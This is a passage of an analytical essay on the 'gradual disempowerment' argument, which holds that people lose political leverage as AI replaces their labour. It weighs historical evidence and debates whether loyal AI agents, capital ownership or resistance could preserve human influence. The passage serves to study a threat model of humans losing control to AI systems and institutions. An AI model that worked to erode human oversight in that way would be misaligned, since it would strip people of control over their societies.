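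These labourers rioted because farmers needed them less than before, and they influenced Parliament by being dangerous. People who lose their jobs to AI could have the same kind of influence as long as governments rely on human soldiers and police. That influence may not get them what they want, though. The courts hanged 19 of the Swing rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia, and the Reform Act gave the vote to better-off men.

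War has given people leverage more directly. Britain's 1918 reform gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, lowered the age to 19 for those who had served in the war, and barred conscientious objectors from voting for five years. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that mobilised mass armies for the First World War raised taxes on the highest incomes much more than countries that stayed out. Many people thought that if the state conscripted young men, it should conscript wealth too.

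Scheve, Stasavage and Massimiliano Onorato studied thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 and found that railways had made huge armies possible and that precision weapons later made them less attractive. This is a rare case of machines greatly reducing one kind of human contribution, so we can see what happened to the influence that came with it. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men of that age to fight in Vietnam. It ended the draft two years later, and 18-year-olds kept the vote. Top tax rates, however, fell a long way in most rich countries over the following decades. The right to vote lasted better than the tax policies, though the tax cuts also had other causes.

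### What schools were for

Kulveit and colleagues also use schools as evidence. They suggest that states invested in education because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers, and they cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan for the idea that states introduced mass schooling because they depended on their citizens.

Her 2022 article, *Education or Indoctrination?*, supports only part of this. Paglayan finds that governments in Europe and Latin America tended to expand primary schooling after civil wars, when rulers had come to fear their own people. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the government expanded schooling most in the provinces that had rebelled. The purpose was to teach children to obey, and she doubts that the economy's need for skills explains the early growth of state schools.

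So these states did depend on their people not to revolt, but they responded by trying to change what people wanted. A government that no longer feared its population might close such schools, and children would lose the reading lessons along with the lessons in obedience. It might also keep the schools open if AI made teaching obedience cheap.

### Pensioners

Retired people seem to be a counterexample to the argument. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet politicians court them. About three-quarters of American citizens aged 65 and over voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those aged 18 to 24. The Reagan administration's proposal in May 1981 to cut early-retirement benefits caused an outcry, and the Senate voted 96–0 against it within days.

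The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues that Social Security, the American state pension, made older people more active in politics by giving them money, free time and a benefit to defend. If she is right, state payments can give political influence to people who do little paid work.

Pensions don't depend only on votes, however. Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin compared 142 countries between 1960 and 1990 and found that democracies spent no more on pensions than similar non-democracies. Something else must sustain pensions in autocracies, perhaps workers who have parents to support and expect to grow old themselves.

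Those workers also make the example hard to extend to a fully automated economy. Pensioners are a minority who share their voting rights with people the state still needs, so a government can't easily take the vote from pensioners alone. Under full automation, nearly everyone would be in the pensioners' position. Duvenaud told Wiblin that if everybody lived on payments from a fixed pot, each group's gain would be another's loss, and people would have more reason to want one another silenced. He conceded that they might instead join forces to demand a bigger pot.

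Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, offers a small preview. When the state asked voters in 1999 whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings, 83% said no, and politicians left the dividend alone. After oil prices fell, the governor cut the 2016 payment to about half of what the usual formula would have given, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans influenced the policy through their votes alone, though less reliably when money was short.

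### Could loyal AI replace human labour as leverage?

Critics of the disempowerment argument reply that people can keep their influence without working if they have AI systems that are reliably loyal to them. A shareholder could ask her system whether a proposed change to the company would reduce her power, and vote against it if so. A citizen could do the same before an election. People wouldn't have to coordinate, since each would only be protecting their own position.

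Defenders of the argument answer that this overestimates how much control even powerful people have today. A prime minister or chief executive spends much of the day doing what the institution requires, so an AI system that helps her do the job well may end up serving the institution too. Good advice may also be useless unless people can act on it. A citizen's AI might tell him truthfully that he is losing influence and that only drastic reform would help, but then refuse to help him organise because the law forbids it to.

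Competition is a more serious difficulty. Suppose two companies, A and B, start out equally powerful. A tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible. B gives its AI the same instruction but adds that its human owners must stay in charge. If that condition slows B down, A may win. Critics reply that B's AI can pursue power in exactly the same way and consult the owners only about what to do with the proceeds, so the condition should barely slow B down.

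Much then depends on whether keeping humans in charge sets a company back once or every year. The table shows B's share of the two companies' combined power in each case.

| Years later | B loses 10% of its power once | B grows 2 percentage points a year more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 50% |
| 50 | 47% | 27% |
| 200 | 47% | 2% |

B easily withstands the single loss. The yearly loss looks smaller at first but eventually almost eliminates B. The critics are probably right about B if researchers can make AI loyal once and for all, while the defenders are probably right if every new generation of AI has to go through slow checks that less careful rivals skip. Nobody knows yet which of these cases is closer to the truth.

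Even if the critics are right, they defend only the influence of people who already have some. They accept that most people might lose their jobs while a few keep control of the machines. A bus driver with a loyal AI but no savings or shares would have an excellent adviser but few resources for it to use. Her influence would also be favour-dependent, in Pettit's sense, if the company running the AI could retrain it at will.

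A group could also do worse when each member has their own loyal agent than when one agent serves everyone. Suppose ten people share a lake, and each extra fish that someone catches now means two fewer later. The person who catches it gains one fish now and loses only a fifth of a fish later, so an agent loyal to that person will keep fishing. An agent that served all ten would stop, because the group loses two fish for each extra one caught.

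The catch in that lake still depends on what people want, but in the same perverse way as the commuters' journey times. A single agent would avoid the problem, but someone would have to decide how it weighs the ten people's wishes against one another. The ten could instead keep their own agents and agree on rules for them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit compares some replies to the gradual disempowerment argument to a shell game, in which the hard part of the problem keeps moving out of sight. For example, someone might say that the state will support households when wages disappear, that voters will make sure it does, and that loyal AI will keep voters powerful. But the state may decide what the voters' AI is allowed to do. Kulveit and colleagues make the related point in their paper that using one part of society to correct another can overload the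 part that still works.

The comparison is fair when a reply only moves the problem elsewhere, but some arrangements do support one another. Courts protect elections, and elected governments fund courts. Such a circle can last a long time if each part is strong enough to resist the others, so the objection shows only that someone has to explain where that strength will come from.

### Would owning the machines be enough?

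Capital is one possible source, since people who own the machines could live on the profits. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that owning capital won't protect them. Like Duvenaud, he compares human owners to the landed aristocracy of the Industrial Revolution.

The comparison is less discouraging than it sounds, because ownership protected landowners for several generations and other people had to organise to take their power away. Landowners held most of the seats in the House of Commons until the 1880s, about a century after British industry took off. Their power declined after cheap American grain cut their rents, a wider electorate supported taxes on their estates, and the House of Lords lost its veto in 1911.

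Duvenaud also expects an owner's life to be comfortable at first, and perhaps for a long time. He worries about what happens once the machine economy has doubled so often that land or energy becomes scarce again. An acre that houses one family might then be able to run millions of digital minds, and a government might see the family's use of it as "criminally decadent". Property rights would protect the family only as long as whoever enforced them still wanted to.

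Automation would also come much faster than the landowners' decline if machines could build more machines. An economy that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years. Owners who reinvested everything could keep their share, but those who spent much of their profits would fall behind, like company B in the right-hand column of the table.

### Will people resist?

Jedlička thinks the argument leaves out how people will respond. He expects AI to divide societies. Workers and companies that make their living from AI would defend it, and people who had lost jobs or freedom to it would organise against them. Many of those losing their jobs this time are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the nineteenth-century machine-breakers. He also doubts that the change will be global and uniform, since the European Union protects workers more than the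 United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly.

One of his examples is the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike. After 148 days, the studios agreed not to credit AI as a writer or make writers use it. The strike illustrates corrective feedback well, because a threat to people's work led them to act and their action reduced the threat. But it succeeded because the studios still needed scripts from humans. If a studio could get equally good scripts from a machine, a strike would save it money instead of putting pressure on it.

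Boycotts have the same weakness, since they hurt a company less as households' share of its sales falls. So we can't count on resistance to grow with the problem, because several of its main tools get weaker as people become less necessary. Street protest and revolt would stay effective longer, since they don't depend on having a job. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to let governments predict unrest and stop it early, and Jedlička is right that they mostly assume this rather than show it. But he accepts that disempowerment might continue for a long time before any unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen those in power and delay change for decades.

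His best point is that people can see the change coming and act while employers and armies still need them. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for a case where the expectation of very powerful AI changes society enough to redirect the technology before it arrives. Such a reaction could bring only a few years' delay. It would do more if people used it to win things that don't depend on their labour, such as shares in the machines, legal limits on autonomous weapons or a stronger vote. The 18-year-olds who got the vote during the Vietnam War kept it after the army stopped drafting them, but the country still needed them for almost everything else.
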